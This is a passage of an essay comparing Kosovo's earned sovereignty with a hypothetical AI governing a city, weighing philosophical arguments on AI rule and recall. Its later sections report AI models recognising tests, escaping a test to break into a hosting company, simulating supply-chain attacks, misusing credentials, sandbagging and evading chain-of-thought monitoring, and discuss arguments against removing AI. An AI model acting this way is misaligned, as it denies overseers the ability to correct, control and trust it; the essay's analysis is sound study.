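The constitution also makes the European Convention on Human Rights directly binding on Kosovo's courts. But Hohler and Sonczyk argue in *The Role and Impact of the European Convention on Human Rights* that this protection is incomplete because the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does not supervise it. People in Kosovo cannot take their government to that court because Kosovo does not belong to the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention. Kosovo applied to join in 2022, and Serbia has lobbied against the application. Governments that keep Kosovo out,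 partly because they doubt its treatment of minorities, also keep those minorities from taking cases to the Strasbourg court.

Protections that need the majority to keep cooperating have done less well. In 2005 UNMIK worried that only about one judge in twenty was a Serb. In late 2022 Serb judges and prosecutors resigned together in a dispute with Kosovo's government, and on 15 July 2026 they withdrew their resignations. Kosovo's judicial and prosecutorial councils and its acting president accepted the resignations anyway. The EU diplomatic service's *Statement by the Spokesperson on yesterday's decision by the Kosovo Judicial Council* says these decisions appear incompatible with Kosovo's own law.

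In October 2026 the parliament also amended the law on the Specialist Chambers, a court with foreign judges in The Hague that Kosovo had created in 2015 to try crimes from the end of the war and its aftermath. The Chambers had just delivered a judgment that led the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to appeal for calm. According to Albeu, the Commission thought the amendments raised serious questions about judicial independence and witness protection. Kosovo's president sent them back to parliament on 22 October, so at least one domestic check was working.

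### The association of Serb municipalities

The longest dispute over Kosovo's promises is about an association of its Serb-majority municipalities. Kosovo and Serbia agreed in Brussels in April 2013 to set it up, with a role in local economic development, education, health and planning. The EU had presented the deal as a step towards Europe for both, and that autumn it opened negotiations with Kosovo on an association agreement, which has been in force since April 2016. Kosovo has still not formed the association of municipalities.

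This looks like a textbook case of the commitment problem, but Kosovo's government has reasons that are more than excuses. Java News' *"Gogoli" që mund t'ia hapë Kosovës dyert e Evropës* sets out the history. In 2015 the two sides agreed on principles for the association, and Kosovo's Constitutional Court then ruled that some of them did not meet constitutional standards. The ruling limited the form the association could take but did not forbid it. Albin Kurti, then in opposition and now prime minister, argued that a single-ethnic body with executive powers could stop the state from functioning, and he once showed parliament a map of Kosovo without its north. His fear is understandable, because in Bosnia a Serb entity has often blocked the central government.

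In 2023 Kosovo and Serbia accepted a new agreement, which promised Kosovo's Serbs "an appropriate level of self-management". Kurti's government now wants Serbia to sign that agreement first and to withdraw a letter expressing reservations about some of its obligations. It also wants Serbia to hand over Milan Radoičić, whom Kosovo has charged over an attack on its police at Banjska in September 2023. The EU says both sides must carry out what they agreed without preconditions.

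Kosovo has meanwhile closed many of the offices that Belgrade ran for Serbs, though their schools and hospitals still mostly belong to the Serbian system. Agon Maliqi, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, thinks the association could bring those schools and hospitals under Kosovo's law. If he is right, Kosovo's government is refusing something that could extend its authority, and the harm it fears must be largely political.

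A change in Belgrade may do more than the EU's offers have. After Serbia's Student List, the movement opposed to President Aleksandar Vučić, won the election of 25 October 2026, Kosovo's minister for communities, Nenad Rašić, said his government was more ready to form the association. Albeu's *Rashiq links the government's greater readiness for the Association to developments* notes that it is unclear whether he was speaking for his colleagues. Kosovo's ruling party has denied any change of position.

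### The measures of 2023

In June 2023 the EU suspended both funds for Kosovo and bilateral meetings with its government. Most Serbs in the north had boycotted local elections that spring, and tensions had risen sharply when the winning Albanian mayors took office in four Serb-majority municipalities. Rioters had injured dozens of NATO soldiers. European Commission (2025) called the EU's measures "temporary and reversible" and made their removal depend on a lasting reduction of tension in the north.

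Serbs voted in the next local elections, on 12 October 2025, and the Albanian mayors peacefully handed over to the winners. In December the Commission released money for four projects, which media in Pristina valued at €34.6 million. Its letter, quoted in European Western Balkans' *Good news for Kosovo* (2025), gave the reason as "the proper transfer of local government in the north". *EU to scrap Kosovo sanctions and unlock over €200mn in funding* (Dimitrievska, 2025) reports that von der Leyen then promised another €205 million for early 2026. By March the Commission had lifted all the measures, according to European Western Balkans' *Kosovo leaders welcome lifting of all EU punitive measures* (2026).

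The handover of the town halls was a good condition because everyone could see whether it had happened, and no one had to argue about whether progress was "substantial". Eide had recommended small, enforceable demands of this kind. But the handover took more than two years, and it depended on Serb voters and Belgrade as well as on Kosovo's government. The EU's measures didn't hurt Kurti at home, since he increased his share of the vote in December 2025. The EU was also slow to pay. In January 2026 officials told RFE/RL that Kosovo had not yet received the first of the released money. They were still discussing the technical steps for lifting the measures, because the EU had imposed them in such an unusual way. Leaders who comply and then wait months for the reward will give less weight to the next promise.

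In July 2026, four months after the last measures ended, the authorities demolished about eleven villas and other buildings beside a lake in the Serb-majority north. The Commission criticised demolitions there because they ignored legal procedures and went ahead while owners were still challenging them in court. *Ndryshimi i pushtetit në Serbi* quotes the Serb political scientist Ognjen Gogić, who says such cases have convinced Serbs that Kosovo's institutions do not follow the law when decisions affect them. The government had also been closing Serbian-run institutions throughout the years when the money was frozen, so the measures seem not to have changed its general policy much even while they were in force.

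### Supervising a state that can say no

To address the commitment problem, Ahtisaari proposed keeping a supervisor in Kosovo after independence, with power to annul laws and dismiss officials. Pieter Feith, who held that post until 2012, explains in *« L'indépendance conditionnelle » du Kosovo*, published by the European think tank ECFR, that he avoided using those powers. He had watched foreign officials in Bosnia overrule elected politicians, and he wanted Kosovo's leaders to answer to their own parliament and courts.

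Feith gained some concessions at the end, including a separate television channel in Serbian. This fits the calculation, because the government was impatient to see supervision lifted and Feith's office and its backers could still refuse to lift it. He narrowly failed to secure an association of Serb municipalities under Kosovo law, and he now thinks that more willingness to use his remaining authority "might have settled this issue long ago". Perhaps it would have, but he could not easily have made such a body work in the north, where Kosovo's government had little control and Belgrade opposed the whole settlement.

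Ciorciari gives more general reasons for doubt. Drawing on more than 150 interviews, he studied six ventures in which governments agreed to share authority with foreigners: war crimes courts in Sierra Leone, Cambodia and Lebanon, UN policing in Timor-Leste, an anti-corruption commission in Guatemala, and a scheme in Liberia that let foreigners co-sign certain official decisions. These ventures could deliver useful services, such as trials or policing, as long as local leaders and foreigners wanted compatible things, but they seldom produced lasting reform of the country's own institutions.

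His explanation is close to the commitment problem. A weak government in a crisis will agree to almost anything, but it keeps the sovereign right to withdraw its consent, and using that right gets easier as the government recovers and foreigners turn to other problems. In Guatemala, the UN-backed commission helped bring down one president in 2015 and then investigated the next, Jimmy Morales. Morales refused to renew its mandate, and it closed in 2019.

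These were among the best-funded ventures of their kind, so their poor record on reform is hard to blame on a lack of money. But they all dealt with the rule of law, where foreigners need help from the officials they are trying to restrain. Ciorciari chose that field partly because it was a hard case, and supervision may work better for elections or public finance. His cases also lack a comparison with similar countries that had no such help, so it is hard to say how much worse things would have been without it.

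Recognition makes this problem worse for a supervisor, who usually needs the consent of an independent state's leaders. UNMIK did not need the consent of Kosovo's leaders. Yet giving foreign supervisors permanent powers would make the new state less independent than existing states, and the supervisors would need oversight too. UNMIK's human rights panel dealt with 527 complaints against the mission, according to Hohler and Sonczyk, but could only make recommendations to the official who ran the mission.

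### Powers in stages

A territory can also receive powers one at a time, before anyone recognises it. Each transfer is a smaller reward than recognition but comes sooner, and the body that grants it can often take it back. Northern Ireland is probably the best example. London suspended the regional assembly in 2002 amid allegations that the Irish Republican Army was spying on the government. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, its political allies accepted the police early in 2007, and that May they entered a new regional government. The IRA has not rearmed. There were other pressures, including anger in Ireland and America over a murder and a bank robbery in which IRA members were suspects, but the suspension gave the group's leaders a clear reason to finish disarming.

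London could suspend Northern Ireland's assembly because Northern Ireland remained part of the United Kingdom. A territory on its way to independence eventually receives the last of its powers, and after that nobody can suspend its assembly. Transferring power in phases gives leaders years of practice and outsiders years of evidence, but the commitment problem still has to be solved at the end.

### EU membership as a second prize

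For new states in Europe, the prospect of EU membership could be a reason to keep governing well after recognition. There is decent evidence that this incentive works under certain conditions. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier found that governments in the Eastern European countries that joined in the 2000s adopted EU rules when they believed the promise of membership and compliance did not threaten their hold on power. Latvia eased its citizenship rules for Russian speakers in 1998 under pressure from European organisations, and kept the changes after joining the EU in 2004.

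Kosovo has much less reason to believe the promise. It applied in December 2022, but the Commission cannot give its opinion on the application until the member governments ask for one. They had not asked by June 2026, when the European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Kosovo* (2026) urged them to act. Five of those governments do not recognise Kosovo, and each has a veto over new members. Membership would be worth a great deal to Kosovo, so V is large, but p depends more on the Spanish and Cypriot governments than on anything Kosovo's government does. Kosovo already follows the EU's foreign policy closely, including its sanctions on Russia, yet it has not even received the questionnaire that the Commission sends to applicants.

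Kosovo's neighbour Montenegro, which every EU member recognises, has opened all 33 chapters of its membership negotiations and provisionally closed 21. Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* reports that Montenegro could finish the talks in December 2026. Montenegro is also smaller and has no dispute over its existence, so recognition cannot fully explain its progress. North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to satisfy Greece, and now has to amend its constitution to satisfy Bulgaria. Its experience may lead politicians in Kosovo to doubt that a painful concession on the Serb municipalities would bring membership closer.

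The EU has its own commitment problem once a country has joined. Hungary met the conditions and joined in 2004, but from 2010 its government weakened the courts and the independent press. The other members could not expel it, but from 2022 they froze billions of euros in funds, which they could do because the EU pays its members in instalments.

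## Could an AI gain a right to rule by governing well?

The governments in all these cases based their claims only partly on good government, because they also claimed to act for a people. Kosovo's leaders, for example, could point to elections and to most residents' wish to govern themselves. An AI that governed a city would belong to no people, and unless somebody had voted for it, its claim to rule would rest only on its results. Its case would therefore be a purer test of performance legitimacy than any territory's could be.

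The philosophers and AI writers discussed below do not draw on earned sovereignty, so the comparison is an analogy, not an established argument. Whether an AI has a right to rule is also a moral question. It might have that right even if no state accepted it, and acceptance by every state might not be enough to establish the right.

### A task, an office or an irrevocable power

A city could delegate a task to an AI, such as timing the traffic lights, while officials stayed responsible for the result. It could give the AI a public office, with power to make binding decisions until somebody removed it. Or it could give the AI authority that no human body could revoke. Only the third option would put the AI in a position like that of an independent state.

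The best-known example is Albania's Diella, an AI that has the title of minister but does not yet do much. It began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence", with a role in public procurement, where corruption is a persistent problem. A year later it had no staff, building or budget, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and the technical specifications were barely finished. Prosecutors were also investigating officials at the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, though nothing suggested that anyone had used Diella to do it.

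Rama told the UN General Assembly that month that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement procedures. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, contrary to the original idea. If that happens, Diella will have a delegated task under human authority. But the government never named a person who was legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and a company that loses a tender needs somebody to sue. The main opposition party has taken this question to Albania's Constitutional Court.

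An AI's title is a poor guide to its power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, distinguishes between handing off trust and handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them grave harm if the systems chose to. They hand off decisions when they let the systems decide, including when a person formally approves each decision but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends.

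A council that lets an AI operate the water supply under detailed instructions is trusting the AI without giving it decisions to make. Letting an AI set the bus timetable does give it decisions, but requires very little trust because the council could change the timetable the next morning. The distinction is not sharp, since every state with an army trusts its soldiers not to mount a coup, but it matters for any right to dismiss an AI. If the AI controls the police and the payroll, the council is trusting it to leave when told.

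### A city that runs well

Suppose that a city of a million people, tired of corrupt mayors, put an AI in charge of its police, hospitals, roads and budget ten years ago. The elected council kept the right to dismiss the AI and has never used it. Murders have fallen from 100 a year to 50, and road deaths from 60 to 20. Some residents now want to abolish the council's right of dismissal, because they think the AI has earned its position. Their argument has three premises:

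1. A ruler has rightful authority over people if it serves them, which means that they do better by following its decisions than by relying on their own.
2. A long record of good results shows that a ruler serves people in this way.
3. The AI has such a record.

If these are all true, the AI has rightful authority over the city. Abolishing the right to dismiss it needs a further argument, because a ruler can have authority today without having a right to keep it. A patient may have good reason to follow a doctor's advice, but the doctor has no right to stop the patient from changing doctors.

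The premise about service comes from Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. For example, residents already have reasons to drive safely, and an AI with data from every junction can probably set a better speed limit than each driver would choose. Drivers should then follow the limit, since deciding for themselves at every corner would lose the benefit. They do not need to understand how the AI chose the limit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that they need only be able to judge its record, which makes Raz's theory the most promising one for an AI whose reasoning is hard to follow.

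Parliaments in democracies already let central banks set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Voters can see whether inflation is near its target, even though few could explain the bank's models. A supporter of the AI might ask why people who accept expert control of interest rates could not also accept it for ambulances.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, would go much further. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, a transfer known as handoff. He expects future systems to be smarter and much faster than people. He also expects them to be more virtuous, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. Almost every past society committed great wrongs that its members thought normal, and he thinks ours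 is probably doing the same, for example by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. He thinks an AI that reflected carefully on ethics would be more likely than people to notice such wrongs.

Before handoff, he says, people would need strong evidence that the systems were aligned, meaning that they were not secretly pursuing their own aims. The systems would have to be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences, and stay willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would have to be far more intelligent than people before taking over most decisions. They would also need a record of good decisions in low-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people made the high-stakes decisions in consultation with them. This process is much like earned sovereignty with phased powers. The city's AI has the practical record, but ten years of falling crime are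 weak evidence that it is good at moral philosophy.

### Whether service is enough

David Estlund, an American philosopher of democracy, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian, for example, may know what a family should eat but still have no right to make them eat it.

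Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view among them could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The city's residents might all agree that deaths have fallen, yet disagree about whether the AI gives enough weight to privacy or to keeping old neighbourhoods together. Better statistics would not settle that disagreement, because it is about priorities rather than facts.

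A follower of Raz can reply that the service conception requires more than expertise. Obeying must help the residents act on their own reasons, and Raz adds that the matter must be one where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A speed limit passes that test, but a choice of religion does not, and perhaps neither does the choice of what kind of city to live in. Raz also thought authority varies from person to person. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. So even the theory most favorable to the AI would give it authority over many residents in many matters, which is much less than a general right to rule.

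Philip Pettit would deny that governing well could give an AI a right to rule, even if it got everything right. He defends non-domination, the view that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their basic choices. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master can change his mind. Pettit applies this view to governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. If good results could make a ruler legitimate, a benevolent dictatorship would be legitimate, which he finds utterly implausible. He doesn't think virtue makes a ruler legitimate either. The goodwill of virtuous rulers is more dependable than that of a dictator who only wants to be remembered well, but they can still become corrupt or have moments of weakness.

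AI makes that answer less secure, because a developer might hope to build a ruler that could not lose its virtue. Pettit concedes that his objection would be weaker against such rulers, but he calls the idea fantastical.

Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He doubts that any design could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. That is a guess about engineering and may be wrong. His better objection is that somebody has to decide to install the robot and, later, whether to keep it. If later generations cannot reopen the decision, they live under the will of the people who made it. So even a unanimous referendum for permanent AI rule would not settle the matter for a child born the next day.

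Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extends Pettit's argument to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He starts with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a pet is still a pet even if its owner is kind and lets it roam the house.

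Sparrow considers whether an AI could avoid being a master by acting only as an executive that carried out people's collective decisions. He sees some merit in this, but the final check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and he assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. Even if the AI never wanted to harm people, they would not be free, because it still could. Freedom would require an AI unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of people's interests, which might come to differ from theirs.

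This argument applies mainly to handing off trust. The city's AI may be far from superintelligent. If the council's staff can switch it off and run the city themselves, it lacks the uncontrolled power that worries Sparrow, however many decisions it makes. If they cannot, the AI dominates the residents even if the council signs every order.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this kind of freedom matters so much. People already hand power to elected representatives and bar children from voting, and most voters know little about the issues. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because of the decisions it produces. He also expects most future minds to be digital, so keeping humans in charge might exclude far more beings from power than handoff would.

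These comparisons are weaker than they look, because voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up. If digital minds exist and have interests, that may be a good reason to give them votes, but it hardly justifies letting one AI govern a city.

Still, insisting on non-domination can do serious harm. Suppose that dismissing the AI would bring back the old murder rate, so that 50 more people were killed each year. Anyone who would dismiss it anyway owes the victims' families an explanation. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But this can show only that the residents would be wise to keep the AI, not that it has a right to stay. The case for handoff has the same limit, because it is an argument that people should choose to give AI systems power. Their choice, rather than the systems' record, would then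 authorise the systems to rule.

### What ten good years can show

To know whether the AI has served them, residents need to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose that over the same decade murders in similar cities fell from 100 a year to 70. Then 30 of the 50 fewer murders in the AI's city probably had nothing to do with the AI, and it deserves credit for about 20, which is still a very good result. People who oversee central banks and health authorities routinely make rough comparisons like this.

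Rost thinks such comparisons become much harder when an AI is far more capable than the people judging it. Its decisions may change so much that nobody can say what would have happened otherwise, and it may be able to influence the figures people use to assess it. Somebody must also decide whether those figures measure what matters, and the AI might be the only one able to tell. Even if the overseers could verify that the AI was honest, they would still have to decide what to count. For example, murders might have fallen because the police search homes at night, or because rising rents pushed poor families into the next city. Calling the AI's record good therefore involves a judgement about what a city is for.

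The residents' approval may not resolve these doubts, even if it looks close to consent. Writing about automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses defendants, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that scholars often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. People grow reluctant to question an institution that they deal with every day, and computers give an impression of objectivity. If 85 per cent of residents tell pollsters in the tenth year that the AI should stay, that figure may therefore partly measure habit.

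Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that automation often gives power to somebody new, and that this power needs its own justification even if the institution that hired them was legitimate. The city's residents elected the council, but they did not choose the company that trains the AI and decides what goes into its updates. If the company can change the AI's priorities overnight, the residents may be asking whether the company, rather than the AI, has earned the right to rule them.

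Good results may also fail to win approval. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. He uses legitimacy in Weber's sense, as the belief of the governed that power is rightful. His main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish, yet many users came to ask why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta, Facebook's owner, created an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can help justify how a company moderates posts, but not its power to moderate them in the first place.

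### Rost's six conditions

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, has examined a case much like the city's, but on a larger scale. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role above ordinary democratic governments, which can override it and must renew its mandate at intervals. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, and asks whether it would meet six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary. The conditions are drawn mostly from what people expect of unelected bodies such as central banks and courts. The table applies them to the city.

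| Condition | What it would require in the city | Rost's finding for a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Residents can follow and assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Residents can effectively contest what the AI does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Limited scope | The AI handles only what human bodies cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
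| Resilience | The city still works if the AI fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | The AI must explain its decisions, and somebody can impose consequences for bad ones | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist in any version of the arrangement and get worse as the AI's advantage grew. On legitimacy, he distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might reveal hidden reasoning, but nobody has a theory of how to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification.

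His most useful observation is that the checks on an institution normally work separately. A central bank that keeps its reasoning secret can still have to testify before a parliament, and politicians can still replace its governor. But all these checks depend on overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing well. Transparency, questioning and sanctions would all fail at about the same time if the overseers lost that ability.

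One objection is that an AI people cannot understand was bound to fail Rost's conditions, because he took them largely from democratic and republican theory. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the accountability condition, while a sentencing tool used in American courts partly fails the legitimacy condition because its maker kept its workings secret. This shows that the conditions can be used to distinguish between institutions. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter, though even that person needs a way to judge the outcomes without relying on the AI.

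Rost's findings also depend on a very large gap in ability. If the council were able to hire analysts who could check the AI's work, the city's situation would be much more like the central bank's, and several of the failures might not occur. This is a problem for anyone who wants the AI to earn a right to rule by performing well, because a wider gap between its judgement and everyone else's would strengthen its claim but make that claim harder for anyone else to confirm.

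### Elections and narrow mandates

Suppose the residents could elect the AI to a four-year term against human candidates. Adelstein discussed this possibility as "President Claude" in an interview for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An election would answer Estlund's question, because the residents would have made the AI their boss by choosing it. An election would satisfy Pettit only if the residents also shared control over what the AI did in office and could remove it afterwards. Elections also need other candidates who could do the job, and after ten years the people who used to run the hospitals may have retired.

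A narrow mandate would make the AI's record easier to judge. If the AI ran only the ambulances, the council could compare response times with those in other cities and hire somebody else if the service got worse. But the mandate would be hard to keep narrow. Rost expects mandates to grow because legislators see good results and hand over more, because an emergency seems to justify going beyond the rules, or because the boundaries were never clear. Suppose the city's ambulances get stuck in traffic, so the AI asks to control the traffic lights. Then it asks to schedule the roadworks, and after that to decide where new housing goes. The council might sensibly approve every request and end up with few decisions left to make.

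A right to object may not prevent this. In the European Union, national parliaments can challenge a draft law by arguing that the matter should be left to member states. Twelve did so in 2012 over a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, which covers strikes. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not accept their objection. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support among the governments. A mandate for the city's AI would probably need an independent court that could strike down decisions that went beyond the mandate.

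### A working power of recall

A formal right to dismiss the AI would do little for the city if nobody could use it. The council would need its own control over the computers and the police, information that did not come from the AI, and enough trained staff to take over. It would also have to practise, perhaps by running the city without the AI for one week each year. That would be expensive, and in a bad week people might die who would otherwise have lived. Each good year would make it more tempting to cancel the exercise, so a record that seems to justify the AI's power would also make that power harder to take back.

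The Roman Republic had some success with strong rulers who served short terms. In an emergency, Rome could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. In 458 BC, according to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this partly to other Romans, who expected him to give up power and could make him suffer if he did not. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and within weeks a group of senators killed him because they had no other way to remove him.

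It is harder to say what would make a very capable AI step down. It might be built to value human correction, but then people must trust that the builders succeeded. It might run inside technical barriers that it could not defeat, but nobody has shown that such barriers would work for a superintelligence. Rost leaves open that an AI might accept recall through its own reasoning, because it saw that good government depends on people's trust. Even then, the residents would depend on the AI continuing to think so, and Pettit and Sparrow object to that kind of dependence.

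If people hand control to AI early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process through which they could take it back, something like a constitutional convention. But he opposes a human veto over an AI's individual decisions. A beginner with a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would only make Carlsen play worse.

This is a good argument against interfering with every decision, but it has no force against recall. A national team can leave Carlsen's moves alone and still decide whether to select him. Chess also has an agreed definition of winning, but there is no agreed definition of governing a city well.

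The Forethought interview also raised the opposite possibility, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast" so that we could not take control back. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Future voters might panic after one bad year and throw out an excellent AI. But Odysseus was tied up for only part of one voyage, and his own crew could untie him. A city could copy him by requiring two votes a year apart to dismiss the AI, which would stop a brief panic from removing it without making it permanent.

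Using several AIs from different developers would solve part of the problem, because the city would not collapse if one failed and each could check the others. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might act only on plans that the leading companies' AIs all endorsed, with outside investigators watching for collusion. This would make it harder for any one company to take control, but it would not give residents control over the AIs, and systems trained on similar data could agree because they shared a mistake.

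An AI that the council can really dismiss holds an office, however many decisions it makes. It is no more sovereign than a central bank whose powers a parliament can change. So the safeguards that would make its rule acceptable would also keep it from being sovereign. Hooper and Williams might reply that sovereignty is a bundle of functions, and that an AI could hold some of them, as UNMIK once did in Kosovo. It could, but UNMIK's powers came from the Security Council, and governing Kosovo well, for however long, would not have given UNMIK a right to keep it.

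Earned sovereignty can end with no outside supervisor over the new state, because its people can still control their own government. When Kosovo's supervisors closed their office in 2012, voters could remove the prime minister at the next election, and they have removed several since. If the city abolished the council's power to dismiss the AI, its residents would have no election in which to remove it.

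## Why states might refuse an AI that governs well

Suppose the city abolished the council's right of dismissal anyway, declared independence and asked other states to accept its AI as the sovereign authority. No government has yet faced such a request, so we can only infer the answer from how states have treated territories and how legislators and developers now treat AI systems. Territories with good records have waited decades for recognition, and an AI would have further disadvantages.

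### No people of its own

The right to self-determination belongs to peoples. The city's residents may be a people, and if other states thought them entitled to independence, good government might help them win recognition. But those states would be recognizing the city, and the AI would only be its government, like a king or a cabinet. When foreign states recognize a kingdom, the king gains no claim against subjects who would prefer a republic.

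If voters in an established state put an AI in charge, the state would almost certainly remain a state. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the International Court of Justice observed that no rule of international law requires a state to have a particular structure. Other governments could deal with the state as they deal with absolute monarchies. But the AI's authority would come from the voters, who could give it to someone else the following year. If they had voted to make the AI's rule permanent, foreign governments would have no later election by which to judge whether the residents still agreed.

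AI systems might one day have a claim to be a people themselves, if they had interests, a common history and a wish to govern themselves. But a developer could double their number in an afternoon by renting more computers, and no state would accept a referendum that could be decided that way. This is a problem of how to count AI systems more than of whether they matter morally, and lawyers may eventually solve it.

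States sometimes grant a kind of sovereignty to a body without a population. The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that lost its island to Napoleon in 1798, has no territory, yet more than a hundred states have diplomatic relations with it. These states find the order useful and have little to fear from it. But they don't treat it as a state, and it governs only its own members, so it is a poor precedent for an AI that runs a city.

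### The host state and the developer

The country that contains the city would be its parent state, and could refuse consent for the reasons that Serbia and Papua New Guinea had. The AI's developer would normally own its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds) and perhaps the computers it runs on.

Ownership is the easier problem. Governments often take private property for public use and compensate the owner, so a host state could do the same to keep the AI. If AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, the fact that they are owned would be a bad reason to deny them anything, as it was with slaves.

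The developer's control is harder to deal with. After Japan set up the state of Manchukuo in north-eastern China in 1932, a League of Nations commission found that the independence movement there had depended on Japanese troops and officials. Most states refused to recognise Manchukuo. If a company could change the AI's priorities overnight, foreign governments would probably suspect that the city belonged to the company, or to the country whose laws the company obeyed. China, for example, would be unlikely to treat an Asian city under an American model as independent, however well the model governed.

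The developer could answer by giving up its access to the AI. That would make the city more independent, as the law of statehood requires, but it would leave nobody who knew how to correct the AI if it went wrong. If the developer kept its access, it could spoil the AI's record by installing a bad update before a review, much as Belgrade could worsen Kosovo's record.

### Tests that a model can recognise

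A large prize already attracts opportunists, and an AI adds another problem if it can tell when someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such an AI may behave well only during tests.

In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published results from one experimental training run. The share of test responses in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. A year later, Apollo found this awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. The next Astra model OpenAI released showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These figures come from different tests and do not form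 a measured trend, but they make it unsafe to assume that a capable model cannot tell when it is being tested.

An AI may notice that it is being tested and still act in good faith, just as honest officials notice inspectors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. An examiner may therefore know that a score is distorted without knowing whether it is too high or too low. The tests still helped to compare models, because those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

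Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results on whether it stays within its authority. After its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test earlier in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, planting malicious code in software that other people install. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

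A supporter of the AI can reply that examiners can test it far more thoroughly than any politician. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also uses AI auditors that keep changing a task to provoke misconduct, and these have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Examiners could not have tested a prime minister of Kosovo this way. The city's AI would also have a ten-year record of managing real budgets and ambulances.

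This is a good answer to doubts about the AI's past conduct. But the council could have dismissed it at any time during those ten years. Foreign governments would need to know how it would behave if nobody could dismiss it, and they could not safely test this. They have the same problem with human leaders, as the League of Nations discovered in Iraq, but human leaders grow old and need other people to carry out their orders.

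Researchers can partly check a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this check is getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Its successor evaded this kind of monitoring even better in some tests, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection, so it is stronger evidence of the model's abilities than of its tendencies.

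### Whether the system tested is the system recognised

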